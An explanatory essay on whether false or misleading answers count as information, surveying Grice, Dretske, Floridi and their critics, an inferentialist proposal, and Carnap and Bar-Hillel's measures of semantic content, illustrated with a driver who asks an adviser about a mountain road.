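# Do false or misleading answers carry information?

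## What does it mean to say that an answer carries information?

Philosophers of information study what information is, how to measure it, and how it relates to meaning, truth and knowledge. They have long disagreed about whether false statements carry information. If a traveller asks the way to the station and a stranger sends her in the wrong direction, some philosophers would say that she has received false information. Others would say that she has received no information, only words that looked like it. The dispute matters in practice to anyone who wants to measure how far an adviser, whether a person or an AI system, steers the people who ask for advice, because a traveller who believes a wrong answer acts on it just as readily as one who believes a right answer.

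People use the word "information" for several different things, which is part of the difficulty. Scarantino and Piccinini (2010) call it a "mongrel concept" in *Information Without Truth*, and much of the argument about truth becomes easier to follow once each notion has its own name.

### Semantic content

Both sides accept the notion of semantic content, which is the meaning of a statement, map or signal, whether true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* gives three conditions for it. There must be data, which in the simplest case is a difference that an observer could pick out, such as a red light against a dark dashboard. The data must be well-formed, meaning that they follow the rules of some language, code or system of pictures. And they must mean something in that language, code or system.

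A flashing battery light in a car meets all three conditions, and a driver can read it as factual or instructional content. The factual content is that the battery is flat. The instructional content is to recharge or replace the battery. Instructions are neither true nor false, so the dispute about truth is mainly about factual content.

Semantic content does not depend on the medium, since the same content can appear in English, in another language or in a drawing. On this definition, it does not depend on anyone understanding it either. Egyptian hieroglyphs had their content before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone allowed scholars to read them. Semantic content also does not depend on truth. "The earth has two moons" is as meaningful as "the earth has one moon", and a reader who understands both sentences knows how things would have to be for each to be true.

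Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which supplied much of the mathematics in this field, deliberately leaves out meaning and truth. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) wrote that the semantic aspects of communication are "irrelevant to the engineering problem", because an engineer has to build a system that will carry whichever message the sender selects from a set of possible ones. Weaver (1949) pointed out in *The Mathematics of Communication* that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can therefore be equal in Shannon's information, and so can a true message and a false one.

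### Natural and nonnatural meaning

To account for meaning, most writers on the subject start from a distinction that the philosopher Paul Grice drew in *Meaning* (1957) between two uses of the verb "mean". A doctor examining a patient uses it in one way when she says, "Those spots mean measles," and a passenger who hears the bell on a bus uses it in the other when he says, "Those three rings mean that the bus is full."

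If the patient turns out not to have measles, then the spots did not mean measles, and the doctor misread them. If the bus turns out to have plenty of seats, the three rings still meant that the bus was full, and the conductor made a mistake. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the rings nonnatural. Something can naturally mean that *p* only if *p* is true, but it can nonnaturally mean that *p* even if *p* is false.

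Grice added other tests for telling natural from nonnatural meaning. One can ask what the conductor meant by the rings, but nobody meant anything by the spots. One can also put the meaning of the rings in quotation marks (they mean "the bus is full"), which makes no sense for the spots. In *Epistemology and Information*, the American philosopher Fred Dretske points out that English speakers could collectively decide to change what the word "smoke" means, but no such decision could change the fact that smoke itself means fire. People discover natural meanings like this one rather than assigning them.

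Answers have nonnatural meaning, and Grice's account of such meaning helps explain why people believe them. Roughly, a person means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce a belief in her audience, and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce it. Grice compares two ways to make a husband suspect his wife. One is to show him a photograph of another man being too familiar with her, and the other is to draw him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would arouse suspicion even if he found it by accident, but the drawing will do so only if he takes it as an attempt to tell him something rather than as a doodle. An answer is more like the drawing, because the hearer believes it on the grounds that somebody has offered it as an answer, and generally only as far as she trusts the source.

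### Two kinds of information

Scarantino and Piccinini model two kinds of information on Grice's two kinds of meaning. Natural information is what one event indicates about another because the two reliably correlate, as spots indicate measles and smoke indicates fire. Nonnatural information is what a signal means by convention or representation, as three rings of the bell mean that the bus is full. Their later chapter *Computation and information* contrasts smoke, which carries natural information about fire, with the words "there is smoke", which carry nonnatural information about smoke and would do so even if people's use of them bore no relation to the presence of smoke.

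Convention is the most familiar way for a signal to acquire nonnatural information, but Piccinini and Scarantino suggest that biological evolution can also link signals to what they stand for. Vervet monkeys, for example, give different alarm calls for different predators without any convention. Piccinini and Scarantino require only that a signal come to stand for something relative to a recipient. Their condition is looser than Grice's, which requires the sender to have intentions about what the recipient will recognise.

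For Grice, spots cannot mean measles in a patient who has no measles, and Dretske agrees. Scarantino and Piccinini disagree, and require only that measles be more probable given the spots than without them. On their account, spots caused by mumps can carry natural information about measles, because most spots of that kind occur with measles. So whether natural information must be true depends on whether the theorist requires a guarantee or only a reliable correlation.

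What an answer means and what it indicates are separate questions. In an example of Dretske's, eight employees draw straws or flip a coin to choose one of themselves for an unpleasant job, then send their employer a memo saying "Herman was chosen." The sentence means, nonnaturally, that Herman was chosen, and it would certainly lead the employer to believe so. Whether it also indicates that Herman was chosen depends on how the memo was produced. If the employees and their messenger are careful to name Herman only when he has been chosen, the memo indicates that he was chosen, just as crumbs on a boy's lips indicate that he took the cookie. If someone instead wrote down a name at random, regardless of who was chosen, the memo would have the same meaning and the employer might well form the same belief, but it would indicate nothing about who was chosen. Dretske uses the word "information"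 only for what the memo indicates. Scarantino and Piccinini also use it for the memo's meaning, which they call "nonnatural" information.

### The two positions

The veridicality thesis is the claim that semantic content counts as information only if it is true. On a truth-neutral account (often called "alethically neutral" in the literature), false content can be information too.

Dretske and Luciano Floridi both hold the veridicality thesis. Floridi in effect adds a fourth condition to the three that define semantic content: the data must also be truthful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he prefers "truthful" to "true" so that a map can qualify as well as a sentence. Scarantino and Piccinini reject the fourth condition. If a map marks buried treasure in the wrong place, they would say that it gives false information about the treasure, while Floridi would say that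 it gives misinformation, which he does not count as a kind of information. The two sides want the concept for different purposes. Dretske and Floridi want a component of knowledge, and nobody can know what is false. Scarantino and Piccinini want a concept that helps explain how people and animals think and act, which sometimes involves false beliefs.

### A driver, an adviser and a mountain road

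Suppose a driver wants to take a mountain road and thinks it equally likely to be open or closed. She asks an adviser who she believes is right nine times in ten, whichever state the road is in. When the adviser says "open", her probability that the road is open rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and she sets off.

Nothing in this sequence depends on whether the road is open. If it is closed, the driver hears the same word, believes it just as strongly and leaves at the same time as she would if it were open. She learns that it is closed only when she reaches a barrier.

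The adviser's "open" has nonnatural content, which is true on mornings when the road is open and false when it is closed. If the adviser is right nine times in ten, the word also correlates with open roads, so by Scarantino and Piccinini's standard it carries natural information about the road even on a morning when the road is closed. On that morning, by Dretske's standard, the word cannot carry the information that the road is open, because information must be true.

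### Three answers that go wrong

The false "open" is the simplest kind of faulty answer, a plain falsehood. The adviser may have made an honest mistake or may have lied. Misinformation, in the broad sense, covers both cases and misleading content as well, whatever the sender intended. Disinformation is misinformation that is meant to mislead, or that functions to do so. (Usage varies here. Søe, in *A Floridian dilemma*, for instance, keeps "misinformation" for content that misleads unintentionally.)

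An adviser can also mislead the driver while saying only true things. Suppose a rockfall has just closed the road, and the adviser, who knows this, replies, "The ploughs cleared the last of the snow this morning, and two cars have already gone up." Both statements are true, but the driver concludes that the road is open because she assumes that anyone who knew of a rockfall would have mentioned it. Following Grice, philosophers of language use the term "implicature" for what a speaker suggests without stating it. Søe explains cases like this one as a true literal statement with a false implicature. An answer is misleading if it makes the receiver's beliefs less accurate, even if each of its sentences is true.

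An answer can also be false without misleading the listener about what they need to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has left her car's lights on overnight. She is too embarrassed to admit it, so she tells the mechanic over the phone that her husband forgot to switch them off. The mechanic now has a false belief about who was to blame, but he knows why the battery is flat and gives the right advice.

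The third faulty answer is a contradiction: "The road is open, and it is closed." No state of the road could make this true. Unlike a plain falsehood, it gives the driver nothing in particular to believe. If she notices the contradiction, she will probably ask again or ask someone else. In a long answer she might not notice, and might act on whichever half she remembers. Dretske, in *The Metaphysics of Information*, imagines an extreme version. He knows next to nothing about quantum electrodynamics, but he could utter every truth an expert could by asserting each proposition on the subject together with its negation. Half of his assertions would be true, and nobody would learn any physics from them. Bar-Hillel and Carnap's classical theory, however, measures a statement's content by how much it rules out, so contradictions have the most content of all.

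### Why the dispute matters for measuring influence

An answer's influence is the difference it makes to what its receiver believes or does, compared with no answer or with another answer. Weaver separated the problem of influence from the technical problem of transmitting symbols accurately and the semantic problem of whether the receiver interprets them as the sender intended. The problem of influence is how successfully the meaning "leads to the desired conduct", and a message does not have to be true to succeed in this way.

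The choice between the two positions matters, however, if someone uses an existing measure of information to measure an adviser's influence. In a passage on what people ordinarily expect of information, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a wrong answer, like no answer, will leave the questioner with "zero new information". This is sensible for a theory of knowledge. But the driver who gets no answer stays at 0.5 and may wait or look for a second opinion, while the driver who gets a false "open" goes to 0.9 and soon sets out. A measure that puts both cases at zero would miss the false answer's whole effect on her. If an adviser gave drivers only false answers and they kept believing them, the measure would show that the adviser had no influence.

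A truth-neutral measure can count the false "open" along with the true one, but it would assign the same figure to the adviser who gets the driver over the mountain and the one who sends her to a barrier. Anyone who used it would need a separate record of whether the answers were accurate. Defenders of the veridicality thesis can accept that falsehoods change what people do. The same encyclopedia entry, which favours a truth requirement, grants that misinformation and disinformation may achieve their purpose. Defenders deny that this success makes a falsehood information, but they could accept a measure of influence that counted false answers, as long as nobody called it a measure of information.

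## Why do Dretske and Floridi hold that false information is not information?

Dretske used information to explain knowledge. His 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, which later defenders of the veridicality thesis often cite, defines knowledge as belief produced by information. For example, a woman knows that her kettle is boiling if the whistle gives her the information that it is boiling and she believes it as a result. Nobody can know a falsehood, so information that produces knowledge cannot be false. Dretske also hoped to explain how minds arise in a physical world, so he wanted a definition of information that would apply to gauges and nerve cells as well as to sentences, without assuming an interpreter.

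### Dretske's definition

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines the information in a signal by means of two probabilities. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

Here *s* is something at the source of the signal, *F* is a property it may have, and *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, the probability that the tank contains petrol is 1. The second condition requires the signal to settle something that the receiver's knowledge had left open.

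Because of *k*, the same signal can carry more information to one receiver than to another. Suppose a chess player hears that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If she already knows that it must be on either that square or one other, she now has the information that it is on the other. A listener without that knowledge learns only that the knight is not on the first square.

The connection between signal and source must also be lawful, not coincidental. The thermometer in Dretske's room carries the information that the room is at 72°F, because it would not read 72 unless the room were at that temperature. It carries no information about a neighbour's room, even if that room happens to be at 72°F too.

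If the probability that *s* is *F* is 1, then *s* is *F*, so on this definition no signal can carry false information. Dretske required this from the start. As Enomoto points out in *Reconsidering the Second Argument on the Veridicality Thesis, "Semantic Argument"*, one of the three requirements that the 1981 book sets for any definition is that *s* is *F*.

The definition also excludes some true answers. The adviser on the mountain road is right nine times in ten. When she correctly says the road is open, the probability that it is open, given her answer, is still only 0.9. Her answer is true, but it does not carry the information that the road is open.

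### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske gives three reasons for setting the standard so high. One is that with a lower threshold, a signal could carry two pieces of information without carrying the two combined, which he finds unacceptable. Suppose the threshold were 0.9, and a signal gave a probability of 0.91 that the mountain road is open and 0.91 that the café at the top is open. The signal would carry both pieces of information. But the probability that both are open could be below 0.9 (it is about 0.83 if the two are independent), in which case the signal would not carry the information that the road and the café are both open.

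His next reason is what he calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A perfect photocopy of a perfect photocopy loses nothing. With a threshold of 0.9, however, each link in a chain could pass at 0.91 while the chain as a whole fell below 0.9, which would violate the principle.

The last reason again concerns knowledge. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, a person who knows only what was in the bag cannot know that the ball is red. Dretske asks why a probability of 0.94 should be enough for the information that the ball is red if it is not enough for knowledge. He also can find no threshold below 1 that isn't arbitrary.

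Suppes (1983), in *Probability and information*, a commentary printed alongside the précis, replied that the requirement suits only an idealised world. Suppose a client calls his lawyer, who is on holiday. Her office does not know where she is but can tell him that she was due to fly into New York yesterday and to be in Washington tomorrow. The client now has information about where she is, although he can conclude only that she is almost certainly on the East Coast. Scientific experiments also provide information without certainty. A reviewer of Dretske's book had illustrated the definition with a Geiger counter whose click makes it certain that a radioactive source has emitted an alpha ray. Suppes pointed out that no real counter is perfect and that experimenters expect some false alarms and misses, yet it would be absurd to say that their experiments conveyed no information. Physicists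 have also reported the standard errors of their measurements since the nineteenth century, which would make little sense if an instrument's reading guaranteed the quantity it measured.

Suppes was content to accept the two results that Dretske wanted to avoid. People often trust a conclusion less when it depends on several pieces of evidence, because any of them might be wrong. Information also decays as it passes from one person to another, and people expect this and allow for it.

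This seems a good answer to the arguments about conjunctions and copies. Dretske showed that information with a lower threshold would behave less neatly than information as he defines it, but he didn't show that it doesn't exist. The bag of balls example is harder to dismiss, and Suppes doesn't address it. But it supports a threshold of 1 only for someone who already accepts that having the information that a ball is red must be enough for knowing that it is red. So the case for the definition depends on the link between information and knowledge.

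Dretske anticipated the objection that hardly anything has a probability of 1, and replied that only relevant alternatives count. Scarantino and Piccinini explain the idea with a doorbell. If we assume as a background condition that its wiring is sound, a ring may guarantee that somebody has pressed the button. But they doubt that this helps in most cases of practical interest. For example, children sometimes ring and run away, so even if the wiring is sound, a ring doesn't guarantee that there is a visitor at the door.

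### How much Dretske claimed

In a widely quoted sentence from the précis, Dretske says that false information, misinformation and disinformation are no more kinds of information than decoy ducks are kinds of duck. He argues from how people ordinarily describe and treat information. Dictionaries connect it with news, instruction and knowledge. People buy it, sell it, torture one another to get it and put up booths to dispense it, which they would hardly do if it had no connection with truth.

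That is evidence about what people hope to get, but weaker evidence about whether what they get instead counts as information. Someone who buys a horse wants a sound one, but a lame horse is still a horse. The comparison with a decoy duck only helps if false information is not information at all, rather than a defective kind of it.

Dretske's position was also more modest than the slogan. Scarantino and Piccinini cite two passages in the 1981 book. In one, Dretske says that his remark about ducks concerns the "nuclear sense" of information, and that he is "quite prepared to admit" that the word has other uses. In the other, he distinguishes information *about* something from the information *that* something is so, and says that information about *s* comes in degrees, while the information that *s* is *F* is all or nothing. On this reading, he could agree with Suppes that the office gave the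 client information about the lawyer's whereabouts. He could also agree that the adviser's "open" gives the driver some information about the road, even on a morning when it is closed. He would deny only that it gives her the information that the road is open.

Scarantino and Piccinini accept this much for natural information, but they dispute the step from knowledge to information in general. Dretske argued that information is what can yield knowledge and that "since knowledge requires truth, information requires it also." Scarantino and Piccinini reply that information can be the sort of thing that yields knowledge without yielding it every time.

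### Floridi's definition

Floridi starts from a definition popular in fields such as database design and information management, which one textbook he quotes states as "Information equals data plus meaning." In *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?*, Floridi (2005) argues that meaningful data is necessary but not sufficient for information, and that misinformation is only "pseudo-information". *In Defence of the Veridical Nature of Semantic Information* (Floridi, 2007) gives the full definition, that *p* counts as information if and only if it consists of well-formed, meaningful and veridical data.

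Floridi also states the thesis in modal logic as I*ₐp* ⊃ *p*, which means that if an agent *a* is informed that *p*, then *p* is true. In this respect, being informed is like knowing and unlike believing. Floridi limits the claim to factual content that people use to know things. He agrees that an invitation, an order or a music file may be information in another sense unrelated to truth, and he does not regard such examples as objections.

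Floridi's definition of information requires the content to be true but, unlike Dretske's, does not require the signal to guarantee that truth. Floridi (2011), in *Semantic Information and the Correctness Theory of Truth*, considers a watch that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Someone who glances at it now reads the right time by luck. Floridi says that she does not know the time but does hold the information. On Dretske's definition, the watch carries no information about the time, because it would show the same reading whatever the time was. The two would also disagree about the memo that names Herman at random. If Herman happens to be the employee the others chose, the memo is true, which is enough for Floridi but not for Dretske.

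Floridi gives up the guarantee, so he cannot use Dretske's reasons for demanding it. He still links information to knowledge, which he compares to a set of Russian dolls, with truth inside information and information inside knowledge. But a part of knowledge need not itself be true. On the usual account, belief is also a part of knowledge, and beliefs can be false. Floridi therefore needs separate arguments for his fourth condition, and he has offered two that critics have examined closely.

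### False policemen and false propositions

One argument, which Lundgren (2019) quotes in full in *Does Semantic Information Need to Be Truthful?*, relies on a grammatical distinction that the philosopher Peter Geach drew between predicative and attributive adjectives. "Male" in "male policeman" is predicative, because a male policeman is male and is a policeman. "Good" in "good policeman" is attributive, because a bad man may be good at police work. "False" in "false policeman" is also attributive, and it cancels the noun, since a false policeman is not a policeman.

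Floridi concludes that false information is no more a kind of information than a false policeman is a kind of policeman. He tests whether the phrase can be split into two separate claims. "The earth has two moons" is a false proposition, which can be split into the claims that it is a proposition and that it is false. Floridi says it would be a mistake to split "false information" the same way, by calling the sentence information about the number of the earth's moons and then adding that it is false. A genuine kind of information should pass this test, as "digital information" does.

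Scarantino and Piccinini object that the test is circular. To tell whether "false information" splits, one must first decide whether "the earth has two moons" is information, which is the point in dispute. They think the sentence is both information and false, so for them the phrase splits as easily as "false proposition". *False Information*, a post on the blog The Informational Turn, concedes that this is "a fair point" and that the argument needs some extra reason to treat "false" as attributive. Another post on the blog, *Information and Truth*, leans towards the truth requirement, so the concession does not come from an opponent.

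Lundgren adds that Floridi's other examples are weak. Floridi lists "false alarm" beside "false policeman", but a false alarm is still an alarm. If a fire alarm goes off when there is no fire, the right answer to "Did the alarm go off?" is yes. So even where "false" seems to work as Floridi describes, a false X can still be an X.

Lundgren then offers cases in which people seem willing to call something information before they know whether it is true. When two witnesses contradict each other in court, Floridi's account implies that the jury has to work out which testimony is information. Lundgren finds it far more natural to say that the jury has information from both and has to work out which is false. A weather forecast of three to five millimetres of rain seems to be information when it is issued, however much rain falls. Einstein showed that Newton's mechanics was not strictly true, but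 it would be odd to say that he showed it was not information.

Floridi might reply to the last example that Newton's mechanics is truthful enough for most purposes, just as a flat map of a round earth is. Lundgren answers that the same theory would then be information in some contexts but not in others.

The witnesses and the forecast are appealing examples partly because the audience has to wait for the truth. But jurors may also have to wait to find out whether a witness knew what she was talking about, and nobody infers from this that knowledge can be false. Scarantino and Piccinini make a similar point against another critic of Floridi, James Fetzer, who offered "There is life elsewhere in the universe" as a counterexample because nobody may ever learn whether it is true. They reply that, on Floridi's view, the sentence is information if and only if such life exists, whether or not anyone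 finds out.

The cases are better evidence about how people use the word "information", and that usage is divided. Lundgren reports an observation by Pieter Adriaans, another philosopher of information, that people tend to accept both that anyone who gets the information that *p* knows that *p* and that secret services sometimes distribute false information. Since the same speakers accept both, an argument from how "false information" sounds is unlikely to settle much.

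### Falsehoods that help people

Critics also point out that false statements can be useful. *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited* (De Medeiros, 2026) summarises Floridi's 2005 reply. A falsehood may include or entail some genuine information, be indirectly informative, or help someone make a decision. According to Floridi, the information in each case is a truth that comes with the falsehood, not the falsehood itself. This reply fits the case of the woman who blames her husband for the flat battery well, since her false statement includes the truth that somebody left the lights on.

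De Medeiros thinks the reply fails for the idealised models of physics. No actual gas is an ideal gas, and no actual plane is frictionless, yet physicists make accurate predictions with both. The ideal gas model is both false and useful as a whole, and one cannot separate it into a true part and a false part. A physicist would probably say that it gives approximate information, but Floridi has only two labels, information and pseudo-information. Floridi could perhaps answer that the physicist relies on a true statement, such as that real gases at low pressure behave much as the model predicts, but that statement is about the model and is not contained in it.

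A simpler problem is that the driver who hears a false "open" sets off because she believes the false part of the answer. The answer may well come with some truths, for instance that the adviser speaks English or that the road exists, but none of them explains her decision. Fresco and Michael, in *Information and Veridicality*, conclude that the veridicality thesis is false if "information" is to help explain human cognition. Part of their reason, as de Medeiros reports it, is that people process true and false content in the same way. This leaves Floridi's definition intact as an account of what knowledge requires, but makes it a poor guide to why people believe and act as they do.

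### The argument from semantic loss

Floridi's other argument is about how a text can lose information. Floridi imagines that the last manuscript of an ancient work states, truly, that Sextus Empiricus died in 201 AD, when Simplicius went to Rome. A fire could destroy this information, and so could a copyist who shuffled the letters. A copyist could also write, falsely, that Sextus was alive in 201 AD, when Simplicius went to Alexandria. Something has surely been lost in this case too, although the page is intact and the sentence is grammatical. If false sentences were information, Floridi argues, the manuscript would contain as much as before, and the loss would be unexplained.

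He presents this as the last step of a longer argument, which starts from four principles about the informative content of propositions:

- No piece of information has a negative amount of content.
- Two different pieces of information together have the sum of their separate contents.
- A proposition whose probability is 1 has no content.
- A proposition with no content is not information.

The argument starts from the assumption that all propositions are information, then excludes those that cause problems. "The coin will land heads or it will not" has a probability of 1, so by the last two principles it has no content. The argument therefore excludes it, along with every other tautology. It also excludes contradictions, because their probability is zero and they would otherwise have the most content under the classical theory.

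That leaves propositions that could be true or false. By the first two principles, each new one adds to the total, so a database would become steadily more informative even if every second entry denied the one before it. Floridi calls this "utterly implausible". Someone who hears that *p*, then hears that not-*p*, and cannot tell which message to trust is left with no information. He therefore requires that inconsistency can reduce content. The altered sentence about Sextus shows that falsehood can reduce it too, so he also removes the false propositions, leaving only true ones.

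Scarantino and Piccinini discuss a version in which someone negates every truth in a chemistry manuscript, so that it now says water is not H₂O and the atomic number of gold is not 79. They agree that the manuscript has lost information, but they distinguish three things that "losing information" can mean.

A loss of information can mean that the total amount has gone down. In this sense there is no loss if each negation has as much content as the truth it replaces, and they see nothing wrong with saying so. It can also mean that the manuscript no longer contains the same information. In this sense there is a loss, because "water is not H₂O" is different information from "water is H₂O". Finally, it can mean that the manuscript's contents are now worth less to someone who wants knowledge. There is a loss in this sense too, since false information is worth less than true information.

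They support the distinction with another case. Suppose someone replaces every truth in the chemistry manuscript with a truth of equal content from a biology manuscript. A chemist would complain that the information was gone, even though every sentence would still be true and the total amount of information would be the same. So "losing information" can mean something other than a fall in the total, and the negated manuscript does not show that false sentences add nothing to the total.

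Lundgren instead responds to the argument by denying that all information must be informative. On this view, the word "not" cannot turn information into something else, but it can make informative information uninformative, which is enough to explain the damage. Floridi's fourth principle would then be false.

The second principle also has problems. Lundgren observes that two books that share half their chapters are different pieces of information, but together they contain less than the sum of their contents. Hilmi Demir, another critic, had argued that contents add up only when propositions are independent of one another. A proposition and its negation are not independent. If the principle needs this restriction, it no longer implies that a database full of contradictions keeps gaining information, so avoiding that result doesn't require excluding false content from information.

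Demir also questioned the final step. If someone changes a record from "the coin landed heads" to "the coin landed tails", the two statements are equally probable, so it is unclear why the amount of content should fall. Enomoto replies on Floridi's behalf that Floridi must have meant a quantity that depends on probability but is also greater when a proposition is true. On that reading, changing "heads" to "tails" reduces the content if the coin landed heads.

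Even so, Enomoto finds a gap in the argument. If a manuscript has ten true sentences, each worth one unit, and a scribe adds an eleventh true sentence, the total is eleven units. If a later copyist makes the new sentence false, its value drops, perhaps to half a unit or to zero, and the total falls to between ten and eleven. That is less than the total with the true sentence, but no less than the total before the scribe added anything. Floridi had excluded inconsistent propositions because adding them could bring the total below its earlier level. To exclude all false propositions on the same grounds, he would have to say that each has negative content, so that adding one subtracts from the content of the rest.

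Floridi never says that false propositions have negative content. In the first version of the paper, Enomoto (2023) called this assumption impossible and concluded that Floridi's defence of the thesis had failed. In the later version, Enomoto allows that false propositions may fall outside the principle that content is never negative, because Floridi states that principle only for information. But the argument then rests on an unusual idea of content, even though Floridi had described his principles as uncontroversial.

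Floridi's argument is also somewhat circular, like the argument about policemen. He says that of the two sentences about Sextus, the true one "would count as information" and the false one would not. An opponent who already thought that false sentences can be information has no reason to accept this.

### A sentence that denies it is information

Lundgren has a further objection, which he first published in 2015. Lundgren asks the reader to consider this sentence:

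(1) This is not semantic information.

The sentence "This sentence is not information" is grammatical and easy to understand, so it appears to meet every condition in Floridi's definition except perhaps truth. If it is true, then it is well-formed, meaningful and true, so it is information by that definition. But it says that it is not information, so it must be false. If it is false, it fails the truth condition and is not information. But that is what it says, so it must be true. On Floridi's definition, then, the sentence is information if and only if it is not.

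A truth-neutral account allows information to be false, so the sentence poses no puzzle. It is information because it is meaningful, and it is false because it says that it is not information.

The philosopher Thomas Macaulay Ferguson developed a similar paradox and reached the more pessimistic conclusion that theories that allow false information face the paradox about contradictions, while theories that forbid it face this one. Lundgren believes that separating information from informativeness removes the first paradox, so only defenders of the veridicality thesis still face a problem. He considers four possible solutions.

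They could say that (1) is a logical necessity and exclude it, as Floridi excludes tautologies. But the same problem arises for "The sentence written at the end of this paragraph is not semantic information" when that sentence is itself at the end of a paragraph, and its position on the page is not a matter of logic.

They could say that (1) has no meaning. It seems as easy to understand as "This sentence consists of seven words", which is also about itself and is plainly false. Lundgren adds a second sentence to block this route, which in simpler words is:

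(2) Either this sentence has a meaning but is not information, or it has no meaning.

If (2) is false, both of its alternatives are false, so it is meaningful and it is information. That makes it false information, which the thesis rules out. If (2) is true and meaningful, its first alternative must hold, so it is not information. But a true, meaningful and well-formed sentence is information by Floridi's definition. The only possibility left is that (2) is true but meaningless. Few people would want to say that of any sentence, and it fits badly with a definition that requires data to be meaningful before they can be true.

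Defenders might say instead that paradoxical sentences cannot help anyone gain knowledge and so fall outside the theory. Lundgren replies that (1) is paradoxical only for someone who accepts the thesis, and that people can learn a great deal from paradoxes, as mathematicians learned from Russell's paradox that their theory of sets was inconsistent.

Finally, they could follow the logician Alfred Tarski, who avoided the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") by allowing claims about the truth of sentences only in a separate, higher-level language. If the same rule applied to claims about what is information, nobody could state (1), but nobody could use everyday language to call a newspaper report information or to state the veridicality thesis either. Tarski designed his solution for formal languages, whereas Floridi's concept is supposed to apply to ordinary speech.

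Lundgren regards the paradox not as a refutation but as a problem that defenders of the thesis can solve only by giving something up. They may have to give up less than he suggests. He wants to keep true information as a subclass of information, and he admits that "This sentence is not veridical semantic information" causes trouble for his own view. This does not worry him, because "veridical semantic information" refers explicitly to truth, and everyone already has to deal with the liar paradox. Floridi's definition also refers explicitly to truth, so Floridi could say that he has inherited an old problem and will adopt whatever solution logicians find. Lundgren would object that this assumes the link between information and truth, which is the point at issue. But the paradox was meant to show that the link leads to contradiction, so a defender is entitled to assume the link and see what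 follows.

### Replacing truth with inference

In 2011 Floridi wrote that the criticisms of his definition had "been proved unjustified" and that a consensus was growing around it. Fifteen years later, de Medeiros finds no consensus and judges that the theory's defenders have not fully answered the objections. One recent proposal is to keep a form of the thesis that false information is not information, but give up the notion of truth it rests on.

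Collinson, Eckhardt and Pym (2026) begin *Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-Theoretic Semantics* with three properties that Dretske ascribed to information: it is about something, it is true, and a sender can transmit it to a receiver who thereby comes to know it. They replace truth with inferability. Their approach belongs to inferentialism, the view that a sentence's meaning lies in its use, especially in what people may infer from it and what they may infer it from.

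Their basic unit of information, the "inferon", has three parts: a simple statement, such as that the road is open; a marker showing whether the statement is asserted or denied; and a "base", a set of rules from which such statements can be derived. An inferon holds if its statement follows from its base together with the rules that the context supplies. Receivers bring their own rules, so a message in a shared store of intelligence may give an ally information that an enemy with different rules cannot extract. Dretske's *k* also made information depend on the receiver.

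Collinson and colleagues conjecture that an inferentialist version of the veridicality thesis holds, in which information must be correct in the sense that the inference behind it is valid. They acknowledge that this differs greatly from the original thesis, because validity depends entirely on the assumptions in the base, not on truth.

Suppose that the adviser's base contains the report that the ploughs went up this morning and a rule that the road is open whenever they have done so. She can validly derive that the road is open. If a rockfall has since closed it, her answer is false but still passes the test relative to her base, whereas an answer she made up would fail. The new thesis therefore separates reasoned answers from unfounded ones, rather than true answers from false ones as Floridi's does. To bring the two theses closer, Collinson and colleagues would need to explain what makes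 the rules in a base correct and show that derivations preserve this correctness. They leave both tasks for later work.

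## Why does the classical theory make contradictions the most informative statements?

The classical theory, whose treatment of contradictions Floridi wanted to avoid, comes from *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), a technical report that the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel wrote for the electronics laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Shannon had left meaning out of his theory of communication, but people kept drawing conclusions about meaning from it. Carnap and Bar-Hillel proposed a separate theory to measure the information in a sentence's meaning.

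### Content as what a statement rules out

The theory applies to very simple languages that can only name a finite number of things and say whether each has certain properties. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's running example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. A "state description" gives both facts about all three people, so there are 64 state descriptions. The statement "*a* is female" holds in 32 of them, and "*a* is a young man and *b* is a young woman" holds in four.

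A statement's content is in effect the set of state descriptions it rules out. "*a* is female" rules out 32 of the 64, and the longer statement rules out 60.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel chose this definition because they thought any theory of semantic information must count one statement as including the information in another if and only if the first logically implies the second. For example, "*a* is a young man" implies "*a* is young", so it includes that information and adds more.

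The classical theory requires a statement's information to include the information in everything it implies. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so it ranks as the most informative even before information is measured numerically. A tautology ranks as the least informative, because every statement implies it.

### Two measures of amount

To get from content to amounts, Carnap and Bar-Hillel give each state description a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The logical probability *p* of a statement is the total weight of the states in which it holds. This is its probability before any evidence comes in. They then define two measures:

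cont(*s*) = 1 − *p*(*s*)

inf(*s*) = −log₂ *p*(*s*)

Suppose A is "the mountain road is open" and B is "the café at the top is open". There are four possible states: both are open, only the road is, only the café is, or neither is. If each state has a weight of 1/4, the scores are as follows.

| Statement | States in which it holds | *p* | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or not A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
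| A or B | 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.42 |
| A | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2 |
| A and not A | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite |

The inf column is in bits, and a statement's score rises by one bit each time its probability *p* is halved. The score grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, which is why the contradiction's score is infinite. Equal weights make the arithmetic easy, but the contradiction would have an infinite score under any weights, because it holds in no state and so its probability is always zero.

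Carnap and Bar-Hillel needed two measures because they found that people's intuitions about amounts of information conflict. By cont, two independent statements A and B measure 1/2 each but only 3/4 together, so B adds just 1/4 to A. This is because both imply "A or B", and cont counts that shared content only once. A third independent statement would add 1/8. By inf, each independent statement adds a full bit, which seems more natural.

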